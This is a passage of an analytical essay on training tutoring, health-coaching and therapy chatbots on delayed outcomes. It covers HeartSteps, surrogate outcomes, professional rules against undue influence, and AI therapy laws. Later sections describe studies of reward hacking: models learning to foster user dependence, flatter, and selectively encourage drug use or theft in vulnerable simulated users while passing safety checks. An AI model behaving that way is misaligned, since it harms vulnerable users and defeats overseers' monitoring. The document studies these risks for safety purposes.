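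A developer could use such an exam to choose between finished tutors, even if the results come too late and too rarely to train them. A trial needs about 700 students per tutor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. A developer could run trials of that size for two or three versions a year, and use simulated students for the thousands of dialogs needed to produce each version. The exam results would also be a check on the simulated students. If the tutor that produces larger gains in simulated students doesn't lead to better exam results, the developer should fix the simulated students before using them to train another tutor.

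## Rewarding a forecast of delayed effects in health coaching

Health coaches face the same delay as tutors. An app that encourages walking may decide several times a day whether to send a prompt, but finding out whether the user's blood pressure has fallen takes months. A developer can compromise by scoring each prompt on its effect that day plus an estimate of its later harms or benefits.

Suppose a prompt to take a walk adds 100 steps today, but the user finds it slightly annoying and walks 40 fewer steps on each of the next three days. A coach trained only on today's steps sends the prompt, and the user walks 20 fewer steps in total. The table shows what happens if the coach sends a prompt every day.

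| Day | Added by today's prompt | Lost to earlier prompts | Net change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 160 |
| 12 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 0 |

Nothing in the coach's daily feedback would lead it to stop sending prompts. On any given day the user walks 100 steps more with the prompt than without it, because the steps lost to earlier prompts are gone either way. A coach with a good forecast would subtract the 120 steps lost later from each prompt's immediate effect. It would still send a prompt on a sunny afternoon near a park if that prompt added 150 steps.

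### Why a myopic system always sends

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this problem for Twitter's phone notifications. The reward is 1 if the user opens a notification and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0, the best policy is always to send, because any notification has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none. This myopic policy gives no weight to the possibility that the user may later ignore notifications or turn them off.

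To forecast the later effects, they modeled how a user's recent behavior changes the chance of opening the next notification. Someone who has just opened three in a row is more likely to open a fourth, and someone who has ignored three is less likely to. Let V be the discounted number of future opens if the system sends nothing now, V⁺ the number if it sends and the user opens, and V⁻ the number if the user ignores it. If the chance of opening is *p*, sending is worth

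p(1 + V⁺) + (1 − p)V⁻

and not sending is worth V. Sending is therefore better when *p* is greater than (V − V⁻) / (1 + V⁺ − V⁻). If V is 5.0, V⁺ is 5.2 and V⁻ is 4.9, for example, the system should send only notifications with more than a 7.7 percent chance of being opened. With a discount factor of 0, all three values are zero, and so is the threshold.

Twitter had usually sent every notification, so its records couldn't show what users would have done with fewer. For example, a user who opens notifications only on weekends will produce runs of opened and ignored notifications, even if neither kind of run affects what she does next. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to guess how much of such patterns was causal, and they tried several guesses in a 33-day experiment. The table compares three policies with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if its predicted chance of being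 opened passed a fixed threshold.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send, up to the daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Forecast, assuming 20% is causal | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Forecast, assuming 40% is causal | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues favor the 20 percent version, which improved on the old rule while sending fewer notifications. But always sending brought in more daily users, and multiplying the first two columns suggests that it also produced more opens in total, up about 2.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent for the forecast. Over 33 days, then, the myopic policy of always sending seems to have done better on the outcome the forecast was meant to increase. Its harms may take longer to appear, since few people turn notifications off in any month, and the experiment found no significant difference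 in how many did. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that opens are not the true objective, because people can open a notification and get nothing from it.

### Randomizing every prompt

Health researchers can test whether prompts cause people to change their behavior by randomizing each prompt. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed a design in which the app randomly selects whether to send a prompt each time it could send one. An ordinary trial randomizes each person once, but this kind may randomize each person hundreds of times. Researchers then compare what people did just after a prompt with what they did when the app didn't send one, and can check whether the difference depends on the weather, the time of day or the number of earlier prompts.

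The first trial of HeartSteps, a walking app, followed 37 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. At each of five times a day, the app had a 60 percent chance of sending some kind of suggestion. The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. A suggestion to walk added 271 steps at the start of the trial but an average of only 59 over the whole trial. By day 29 its effect was no longer detectable, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). In a trial of *daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* with 93 students, any benefit also shrank over time.

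The effect of suggestions may shrink over time because each one weakens the next, or because the app's novelty wears off however few it sends. Researchers could test the first explanation because the number of suggestions a person had recently received was random, which let them compare periods with many suggestions to periods with few. Suggestions seemed to work less well after periods with many, and people then walked less in general.

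Randomizing prompts also lets researchers estimate how untried policies would perform. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) estimates from the same trial's records that using the user's location to decide when to prompt would raise the average 30-minute step count by about 22 percent, or 55 steps.

### The HeartSteps algorithm

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for the second version of HeartSteps that learns when to prompt each user. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which learns by trial which action has the best immediate effect in each situation, but it also corrects for the burden of earlier prompts.

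They measure the burden with a number called dosage. At each of the day's five decision times, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent any suggestion since the last one. A suggestion's contribution therefore halves in a little under three days. Each night the app re-estimates how well suggestions work for this user and how much future walking a higher dosage would cost. It then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to

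Pr(effect now > forecast cost at the current dosage)

but never below 10 percent or above 80 percent. The limits keep the app learning and keep the data usable for later research.

Suppose the app estimates that a suggestion will raise the reward by 0.20, give or take 0.10. (The reward is the logarithm of the step count, so 0.20 means about 22 percent more steps.) If the app forecasts no loss of later reward, the suggestion has a 98 percent chance of helping, but the app sends it with a probability of only 80 percent because of the limit. If the forecast loss is 0.15, the app sends it with a probability of 69 percent. If many recent prompts have raised the forecast loss to 0.25, that probability falls to 31 percent.

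The forecast assumes that a suggestion affects the future only through dosage. This makes it easier to learn from one person's noisy step counts, but it leaves out much of what a human coach is trying to do. If a few prompts get a man into the habit of walking home from work, the benefit should continue after the prompts stop. The algorithm can represent that habit only as an effect that fades along with the dosage.

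It also gives little weight to effects more than a few days away. Liao and colleagues used simulations to choose the discount factor, and got 0.9 per decision in all three rounds. With five decisions a day, a step lost tomorrow counts for 0.59 of a step, and one lost in three days for 0.21. In the invented example, the 120 lost steps would count as about 46, so a coach with this discount factor would still send the prompt. A higher discount factor would fix that but would make the forecast noisier and learning slower, which matters if users give up on the app after a few weeks.

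In simulations based on the first trial, the new algorithm earned more total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of the 37 participants. The average gain was roughly 7 percent more steps in each half hour. But the simulated users responded to dosage exactly as the algorithm assumes. The two algorithms also differed in how they handled changes in a person's ordinary activity, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from the forecast.

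Early results from eight real users show that the forecast reacted too slowly. Seven of the eight walked more once suggestions began after their first week, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps per half hour. There was no comparison group, and the app also encouraged them in other ways. One user responded well, so the app sent many suggestions. The suggestions became less effective for this user around July 10, but the app didn't start sending fewer until July 16. Another user didn't respond at all, yet the app kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20 to 40 percent. Liao and colleagues said they were revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

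### From one deployment to the next

HeartSteps is the main case study in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026). The deployed app took its forecast of long-term effects from the first trial and learned only the immediate effects online. The survey explains that if the app had learned the long-term effects from scratch, the estimates would have been too erratic, because there were so few noisy observations per person. Using the earlier forecast introduced a different error, because it came from healthy adults and the new users had mildly high blood pressure.

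The second version of HeartSteps ran for 90 days per person and the third for 270 days, according to *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025). Researchers are now trying to test forecasts before people use them. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes a simulated population built from a large health dataset, then refined with data from the second and third versions to prepare for the fourth.

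All this work concerns when to send a short message. According to the survey, researchers have tested language-model chatbots as tutors, a therapist and a health coach with real users, but these systems don't use their reasoning to optimize long-term outcomes. The survey also found no study in which a language model reasoned about which of a fixed set of actions to take with real people while learning from the results. A forecast for a coaching conversation would be much harder to build, because dosage measures the number of prompts but not whether a remark made someone feel judged.

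### Surrogate outcomes

A developer who could forecast steps perfectly would still have to ask whether steps are the right thing to forecast. Steps are a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. In HeartSteps, steps in the next half hour stand in for regular activity, which stands in for lower blood pressure and eventually for fewer heart attacks.

A surrogate is reliable if the action affects the later outcome only by changing the surrogate, and if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays the same under the new policy. Half-hour step counts can fail both conditions. Suppose a noon prompt leads a woman to walk at noon instead of after dinner. Her noon count goes up by 2,000, but her daily total doesn't change. A man with a bad knee may add the same 2,000 steps and be unable to walk the following week. The wristband can also count hand movements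 as steps. Because the reward is a logarithm, a prompt that turns 50 steps into 100 raises it as much as one that turns 1,000 into 2,000, though the second is presumably better for the heart.

Early gains can also be a poor guide to later ones. *Randomized trial of two artificial intelligence coaching interventions to increase physical activity* tested two programs on cancer survivors for four weeks. Both increased steps at first, but only one sustained the increase. Over the four weeks, people using the weaker program, SmartText, reached 10,000 steps on 41 percent of days, compared with 28 percent in the control group. In the fourth week, the figures were 34 and 31 percent. A developer who rewarded first-week steps would have overrated SmartText.

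One remedy is to choose a surrogate closer to the result. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses months of step counts and repeated health measurements to look for the pattern of daily steps associated with the lowest cardiometabolic risk. The method treats steps as the action and health as the result. However, it learns from records of what people happened to do, so the association may arise because healthier people walk differently.

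Another remedy is to measure something that should last after the coaching ends. Decentrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, describes a three-month HeartSteps pilot with 60 heart patients that aims partly to improve how they feel about physical activity. Someone who enjoys walking will probably keep doing it, so enjoyment may predict next year's activity better than today's steps do. But a coach rewarded for increasing enjoyment could recommend walks too gentle to benefit the heart. The weak link between clients' talk of change in motivational interviewing and their later behavior also suggests that a plausible theory isn't enough to make a surrogate reliable.

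### How a forecast can turn into long-range optimization

Carroll and colleagues argue that, with retraining, a system that chooses one action at a time by its predicted long-term result can lose its apparent safety advantage over one trained to plan. Their example is YouTube, which in 2016 recommended videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Each choice was a single step, but the predicted watch time depended on what YouTube would recommend next.

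Carroll and colleagues describe a loop in which the developer trains a model to predict the long-term metric for each action, deploys a system that picks the action with the highest prediction, and retrains the model on the results. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method for finding the best long-run policy. Retraining estimates how well the current policy does after each action, and picking the action with the highest estimate improves the policy.

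Suppose a coach has two weeks with each user. In the first week, it can teach the user to plan walks or encourage reliance on the app. In the second, it can leave the user alone or send frequent prompts. The numbers are extra steps over both weeks, in thousands.

| First week | Second week: leave alone | Second week: prompt often |
|---|---|---|
| Teach planning | 10 | 9 |
| Encourage reliance | 6 | 12 |

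The first version of the coach leaves people alone in the second week, except for an occasional random choice. In its records, teaching leads to a result of about 10 and encouraging reliance to about 6, so the next version teaches. Users who rely on the app also walk more when it prompts them, so the next version prompts any such user. When it now encourages reliance in one of its random choices, the result is 12. After another round of retraining, the predicted result is higher for reliance than for teaching, and the coach switches to encouraging reliance. It has found a two-week strategy even though it only ever picked the action with the highest predicted number.

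The argument holds only if the predictions are accurate enough, including for actions the system rarely takes. Without the random choices, the coach in the example might never have learned that reliance increases its reward. HeartSteps' rule of sending a suggestion at least 10 percent of the time, which makes its data useful to researchers, would also supply this kind of evidence. The loop must run long enough, on results from recent versions of the system, and people's behavior must stay fairly stable in the meantime. During the third HeartSteps trial, which ran from October 2019 to February 2021, the pandemic changed how much people walked. Carroll and colleagues add that their loop simplifies real recommender systems, and that nobody has studied how much the complications of real systems limit influence in practice.

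If the conditions hold, the system's effective horizon is the longest one its metric covers. A coach that picks messages by predicted step count over a year can come to behave like one trained on a year of rewards, including by influencing users in harmful ways that raise their step counts.

HeartSteps is less exposed to this problem than a general prediction model would be, because its forecast takes account only of dosage. It can learn to save prompts for better moments but not to make someone reliant. The survey also describes people reviewing the system between deployments, removing suggestions that don't work and changing the reward. If a developer replaced the dosage formula with a large neural network that predicts next year's steps from all the app's data, the forecast would probably improve, but it could also assign value to reliance.

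Expert approval avoids the loop as long as it follows MONA's rule against scoring actions by their observed results. An expert who expects reliance to be harmful can keep scoring it low no matter how many steps reliant users take. But her forecast may be worse than the model's, because the step counts never correct it. If the developer tries to improve accuracy by retraining a model of her approval on those counts, the incentive returns. It can also return if she studies last month's counts before scoring this month's messages, though she could at least ask why the users walked more.

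## Professional rules against undue influence

Each of the first four answers tries to train the AI on something better than a quick reaction. Professional bodies have a similar problem with their members. A therapist may want her clients' admiration, a doctor may own part of the clinic he recommends, and a teacher may have strong views on immigration. Professional bodies can't remove these motives, so they mostly restrict what members may do with their influence instead. Under the same approach, an AI's influence on a person is acceptable if it stays within similar rules, whatever objective the developer trained it on.

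### Therapists, doctors and teachers

Psychologists in the United States work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). They may not exploit anyone they have authority over, including clients and students. They may not add a second relationship, such as a friendship or a business deal, if there is reason to expect it to impair their judgment or lead to exploitation. They may not ask for testimonials from current therapy clients or anyone else whose circumstances make them "vulnerable to undue influence". They must end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, probably won't benefit, or is being harmed by it.

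The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) also requires counselors to avoid imposing their own values, attitudes and beliefs. A counselor who dislikes a client's husband can ask what she wants from the marriage, but he shouldn't work toward a divorce just because he would want one in her place. They draw up the counseling plan together, and she can refuse any part of it.

Both associations are revising these codes. The counselors' revision was still in progress in January 2026, according to *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from NBCC, the board that certifies counselors. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a page from the program for the psychologists' August 2026 convention, still refers to a draft.

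Doctors have a similar duty to explain what they are doing. Under the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, patients have the right to receive information and ask questions about a recommended treatment. Even if a doctor thinks that hearing a diagnosis would harm the patient, the AMA considers it unacceptable to withhold the information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient can't make an informed decision.

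Placebos are a hard case for this rule, because they may work partly through what the patient believes. The AMA allows a doctor to use one only with the patient's cooperation. The doctor can say that some of the pills will be placebos without saying which ones or when. *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* (Relias Media, 2006) reports that when the AMA's delegates debated the policy that year, a committee heard testimony that telling patients would cancel the effect. The AMA now says that a placebo may still work when the patient knows to expect one. It also tells doctors not to give one merely to mollify a difficult patient, which is similar to a chatbot flattering someone who is upset.

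The AMA's *Political Communications* (2022) asks doctors who want to share their political views to bear in mind their power over the patient and the patient's vulnerability. They should first judge how comfortable the patient is, and avoid the subject when serious illness is putting the patient or family under emotional pressure. But in the AMA's *Patients and politics*, the physician Jerry Avorn argues that clinicians need to talk to patients about changes in insurance coverage, which affect the care clinicians can give. The AMA's rule allows this, since it restricts when and how doctors raise politics but doesn't forbid them from doing so.

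School pupils need more protection in one respect, because they can't choose to leave. The Beutelsbach Consensus, which came out of a 1976 conference on political education in West Germany, forbids a teacher to overwhelm pupils, that is, to catch them off guard with opinions she wants them to hold and so keep them from forming their own judgment. She must also present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians disagree about. In the United States, the National Education Association's code bars teachers from unreasonably denying students access to varying points of view and from using their relationship with students for private advantage.

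These rules allow a math tutor to withhold an answer, since a pupil who works it out is using her own judgment. But a history tutor who asks only guiding questions could use them to lead a pupil gradually toward one party's view of a war. That tutor might score well on a rubric for Socratic guidance and still break the Beutelsbach rule.

### When the law presumes undue influence

Often nobody can prove what passed between a client and an adviser, so English courts can presume undue influence in some relationships. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Some years after leaving, she asked for what remained of the money. The Court of Appeal did not find that Miss Skinner had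 tricked or bullied her, but it held that Miss Allcard could have undone the gifts, because the relationship raised a presumption of undue influence and she had had no independent advice. She lost only because most of the judges thought that about six years was too long to wait before suing.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords set out the modern test for undue influence while considering wives who had pledged their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. A person who wants to undo a transaction must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other side must then produce evidence that she decided freely. Courts presume trust and influence in some relationships, including doctor and patient, but the patient must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Giving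 her doctor her house would meet that requirement, but agreeing to pay his reasonable fee would not.

Independent advice is evidence that a decision was free, but not proof, because people can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence. The judges also told banks that in future they should make sure a solicitor explains the deal to the wife face to face, without her husband in the room.

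Two parts of this test would be useful for AI. The person with less power doesn't have to prove how the influence worked, and the court doesn't have to define manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. If a counseling chatbot persuaded a grieving man to pay for five years in advance, under a similar rule the company would have to explain why he agreed. But the law of undue influence mainly covers gifts and contracts, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gradually replaced a man's friends without selling him anything.

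### Five shared requirements

*Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) combines the American codes for counselors, psychologists, doctors and social workers under five headings, including autonomy, confidentiality and fairness, and compares them with guidelines on AI. The framework is for clinicians who use AI in their work. If the chatbot itself does the tutoring or counseling, the parts of the codes about influence matter most, and they can be summarized as five requirements.

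The person has to consent to the aim, as a patient does before treatment and a client does when agreeing on a plan with a counselor. The professional has to limit or disclose his own interest. Counselors, for example, may not accept a commission for referring a client, and the AMA's code gives patients a right to be told about conflicts of interest. The professional may not exploit the person's dependence on him. The relationship has to be able to end, and the client shouldn't be left stranded when it does. Somebody outside the relationship can review it, through a second opinion, an ethics committee or a court.

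Not every profession has all five. The teachers' codes include little about ending the relationship, probably because it usually ends with the school year. The law of undue influence allows a court to undo a gift but doesn't require anyone to stop giving advice.

### Painful help and pleasant abuse

These requirements don't depend on whether the client enjoys a session. Suppose the woman who is afraid of dogs tells a psychologist that she wants to walk in the park again. He explains how exposure works and tells her that she can refuse any step. She agrees to watch the video of a barking dog, hates it, and rates the session two out of ten. He has broken no rule, but he would have to stop if she were still getting worse after several weeks with no sign that she would benefit.

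Now suppose the treatment has worked and she walks in the park every day. The psychologist keeps seeing her weekly because they both enjoy it. He sends her friendly messages in the evenings, tells her she is the most insightful client he has ever had, and asks her to write a recommendation for his website. She gives every session ten out of ten. Under the psychologists' code, he should have ended the therapy and is not allowed to ask for the recommendation. The friendship probably also breaks the rule on second relationships. If he were a counselor, the evening messages would also break a rule against personal virtual relationships with current clients.

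Training on her ratings would favor the second stretch of therapy. Training on a measure of her fear of dogs wouldn't help much, because her symptoms stay low throughout that stretch. The professional rules can be used to tell good practice from abuse here, even though her ratings and symptoms can't.

These rules are much less effective at separating good practice from useless practice. A psychologist can explain everything, respect every boundary, and offer a treatment that does nothing. He should stop once it is reasonably clear that the client isn't likely to benefit, but he may take months to notice. A tutor who follows the Beutelsbach Consensus perfectly may still fail to teach any history. Such rules therefore need an objective alongside them.

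### What a transcript can show

Chatbots leave a written record of everything they tell a client, which human therapists rarely do. A reviewer or another model could check compliance with many of the rules by reading that record.

| Requirement | What the conversation shows | What a reviewer must find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to the aim | Whether the chatbot explained the exercise and the user agreed | Whether the user is an adult who can consent |
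| Limits on self-interest | Recommendations, sales pitches, requests for reviews | Who pays for a recommendation, and what training rewarded |
| No exploitation of dependence | Romance, guilt about leaving, discouragement of other help | How often the user returns, and who else is in their life |
| An ending | Whether the chatbot ever suggests stopping or seeing someone else | Whether the user can now manage alone |
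| Outside review | Whether the chatbot tells users where to complain | Who reads the records and can order changes |

The second row is the hardest to check from the text of a conversation. If a chatbot recommends a meditation app to someone who can't sleep, the words are the same whether or not the operator gets a commission. Psychologists must decline a role if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. To apply that rule to a chatbot, a regulator would have to see the company's contracts and the chatbot's training objective. A chatbot trained to bring users back will act in some ways like a therapist with a financial stake in not ending therapy, even if it never mentions money. Therapists who charge by the hour have some of this interest too, which is one reason for the rule about ending therapy.

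Dependence is hard to see because it builds up over many conversations. "I'm here whenever you need me" is a kind thing to tell someone on a bad night. If a man has heard it 200 nights in a row and has stopped calling his sister, a psychologist would want to respond differently, but no single transcript would show why.

Even visible violations are hard to catch automatically when they are rare. Suppose a chatbot makes users feel guilty about leaving in 2 percent of conversations, and a checking model catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 180 real cases and 490 false ones, so only 27 percent of its flags would be correct. People could review all 670 flagged conversations. But if a developer used the flags as a training penalty without review, most penalties would fall on conversations with no violation, including some in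 which a therapist had good reason to urge a client to stay.

A penalty also lets a model offset a violation with good work elsewhere, as the penalty in TherapyGym did, whereas good sessions don't excuse a psychologist's prohibited relationship. To keep the rule absolute, the developer would have to reject any version of the model that breaks it, or block any message that does before the user sees it.

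### Laws on AI therapy

American states began regulating AI therapy in 2025, with Illinois among the strictest. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect that August, bars AI from conducting therapy with clients or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, and a state department can fine violators up to $10,000. In effect, the law keeps therapy within the existing licensing system. It exempts self-help materials and peer support, so it is less clear how far it applies to general-purpose chatbots that people use as therapists.

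The same summer, Nevada passed a law prohibiting companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health care license. These laws protect consent by helping users know what they are talking to, but they don't regulate how the chatbot behaves after that.

Utah's 2025 law is the closest to a professional code because it allows mental health chatbots and regulates their conduct. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The company may not sell users' identifiable health information, must label advertisements, and may not use what a person tells the chatbot to choose which advertisements to show. A therapist who recommended sleeping pills because a manufacturer was paying him would break a similar rule.

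California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. Users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. Legislators removed the provision closest to the rule against exploiting dependence, which would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged.

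None of these laws contains much about when a user should stop for good. A psychologist has to consider whether a client should still be coming, whereas a break every three hours only interrupts a session.

### What developers have promised

AI companies have also published rules for their models' behavior, some of which resemble the professional codes. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasizing only some viewpoints. It also rules out treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025, the company added a section to discourage language that isolates people or makes them emotionally reliant on the model.

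Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to try to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also bars businesses using Claude from instructing it to psychologically manipulate users against their own interests.

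Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so writing it for them is fine unless they have said they want to improve. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other support. This test is more flexible than a professional code, and probably has to be, since the same model serves programmers, pupils and grieving people. But the model has to judge what a person would endorse on reflection, and the reliance itself may have led them to endorse it. The student in the earlier example, who gave top ratings to a tutor she couldn't work without, might sincerely endorse her reliance.

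Other people hold a psychologist accountable for breaking the profession's code, but a company that writes its own rules also decides how to train on them, how to test for violations and whether to change them. Publishing the rules helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare the model's behavior with them and complain publicly when the two differ.

### Licenses, conscience and lawsuits

The main objection to applying these codes to AI is that they work among human professionals partly because a professional who breaks them can lose a license. The American Psychological Association can expel a member, and state boards can punish psychologists who never joined. Georgia has copied much of the psychologists' code into state regulation, in *Rule 510-4-02*. In New South Wales, a state council has judged psychologists' conduct since December 2025 by a new code from the national Psychology Board,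 as HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) explains. Enforcement covers fewer people where a professional association is the only enforcer. The American Counseling Association's *Ethical & Professional Standards* invites complaints against counselors who are active members, and chatbots are not members.

The codes also rely on practitioners' own conscience. The psychologists' general principles, such as guarding against misuse of their influence, are ideals that the association doesn't enforce. According to the introduction, conduct isn't necessarily ethical just because the standards don't mention it, so psychologists have to judge such conduct themselves. Even the enforceable standards often depend on what is "reasonable", which the code defines by the prevailing judgment of psychologists in similar circumstances. Chatbots have no comparable group of experienced peers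 whose judgment a regulator could consult.

Liability is the third support, and the objection is weaker here because people can sue the company. In a Florida case, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose companion chatbots he had used. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for her claims of defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't produce a final ruling on what such a company owes its users.

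Someone who favors rules can also reply that human enforcement isn't very good. Therapists work in private, and ethics committees mostly wait for a complaint, which the delighted client with the evening messages is unlikely to make. A chatbot's conversations are recorded. A regulator could test the model on a thousand simulated clients before anyone uses it, and a correction would reach every user at once, rather than changing one therapist as a disciplinary hearing does. Human professionals can also act as outside reviewers. An article by Im (2026), described by Gavazzi in *Ethics and Psychology*, offers psychologists a method for detecting and managing risks, including sycophancy, when their clients also use chatbots for emotional support.

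This reply is convincing for rules that name a specific act, such as asking for a testimonial or claiming a license, but less convincing for rules about dependence. The codes can leave a lot unsaid because most professionals mean to comply. Training on a reward reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior the rules don't mention. If a developer rewards return visits and penalizes guilt about leaving, the model may learn to raise an interesting question about the user's childhood just as she is about to log off. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't include that question, which might be good therapy at another time.

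The professions address this with their rule on conflicts of interest. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a ban on training it to bring people back. A regulator would have to inspect the company's training to enforce the ban, because reading transcripts wouldn't be enough. The ban would also mean giving up part of the original idea, since it would apply to the training objective as well as the chatbot's conduct.

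## How a reward for benefit can be raised by manipulation

If a developer stops training a chatbot to keep people coming back, the obvious alternative is to reward it when people benefit. People disagree about how safe that is. Training can only reward a score that stands in for improvement, and there may be easier ways to raise the score than helping people. Those who favor outcome rewards can argue that a chatbot trained on real improvement has no incentive to flatter or pressure anyone, but that may not hold for a chatbot trained on the score.

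Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that a model already shows occasionally and that scores well, whether or not it is honest. So a model is most likely to learn shortcuts that take little effort. The table lists a possible shortcut for each kind of reward. Plain imitation has no row because it uses no score.

| Reward | Cheapest dishonest way to raise it | Whose beliefs it has to change |
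|---|---|---|
| Student's or client's rating | Flatter them | The person's |
| Expert's approval | Write messages that look skillful | The expert's |
| Exam taken alone | Drill the questions likely to come up | Nobody's |
| Symptom questionnaire | Persuade the client that the symptoms are mild | The client's |
| Improvement since the start | Make the starting score worse | Sometimes the person's |
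| Average among people who finish | Drive off the hard cases | Nobody's |
| Results while the system is in use | Make the person dependent on it | Often the person's |

### What real users reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train its chatbot on users' reactions. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, which about 0.1 percent did, and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28 percent more of them than a version trained without that reward, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, a model could end up repeating goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly.

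The heart predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react well to them. A tutor that won't give the answer yet would probably get lower scores too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots on a live service, found a similar bias against questions. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the concrete answer that came later, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favored long answers over questions. The developers didn't train on its predictions directly and used them only as an extra score for ranking replies.

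Users also approve of some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in the areas where coaches and therapists work, at about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health and wellness. Users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist.

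Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have adopted judgments or taken actions that weren't their own, but stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Later ratings can therefore reveal influence that people come to regret, but people who don't know that a belief is false will keep approving of the chatbot that confirmed it.

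The drop in approval results partly from the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Developers also don't have to train on raw thumbs-ups. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so using the reward model neither reduced the problem nor worsened it much.

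### Learning whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether training on ratings teaches a chatbot to harm vulnerable people. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training. In their therapy setting, each user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and a language model predicted how the user would rate the chatbot's reply. The researchers called users *gameable* if they gave high ratings to replies that supported the temptation. When every user was gameable, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

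The researchers then made only 2 percent of users gameable. The model received background notes that described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged the gameable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't say who was gullible.

Harm targeted this way is hard to find. If a model misleads nine in ten of the gameable users and nobody else, 1.8 percent of its conversations are harmful, and a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 40 percent chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the targeting model from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked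 better but not reliably. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but borderline conversations still got through, and the model learned from them to encourage harm.

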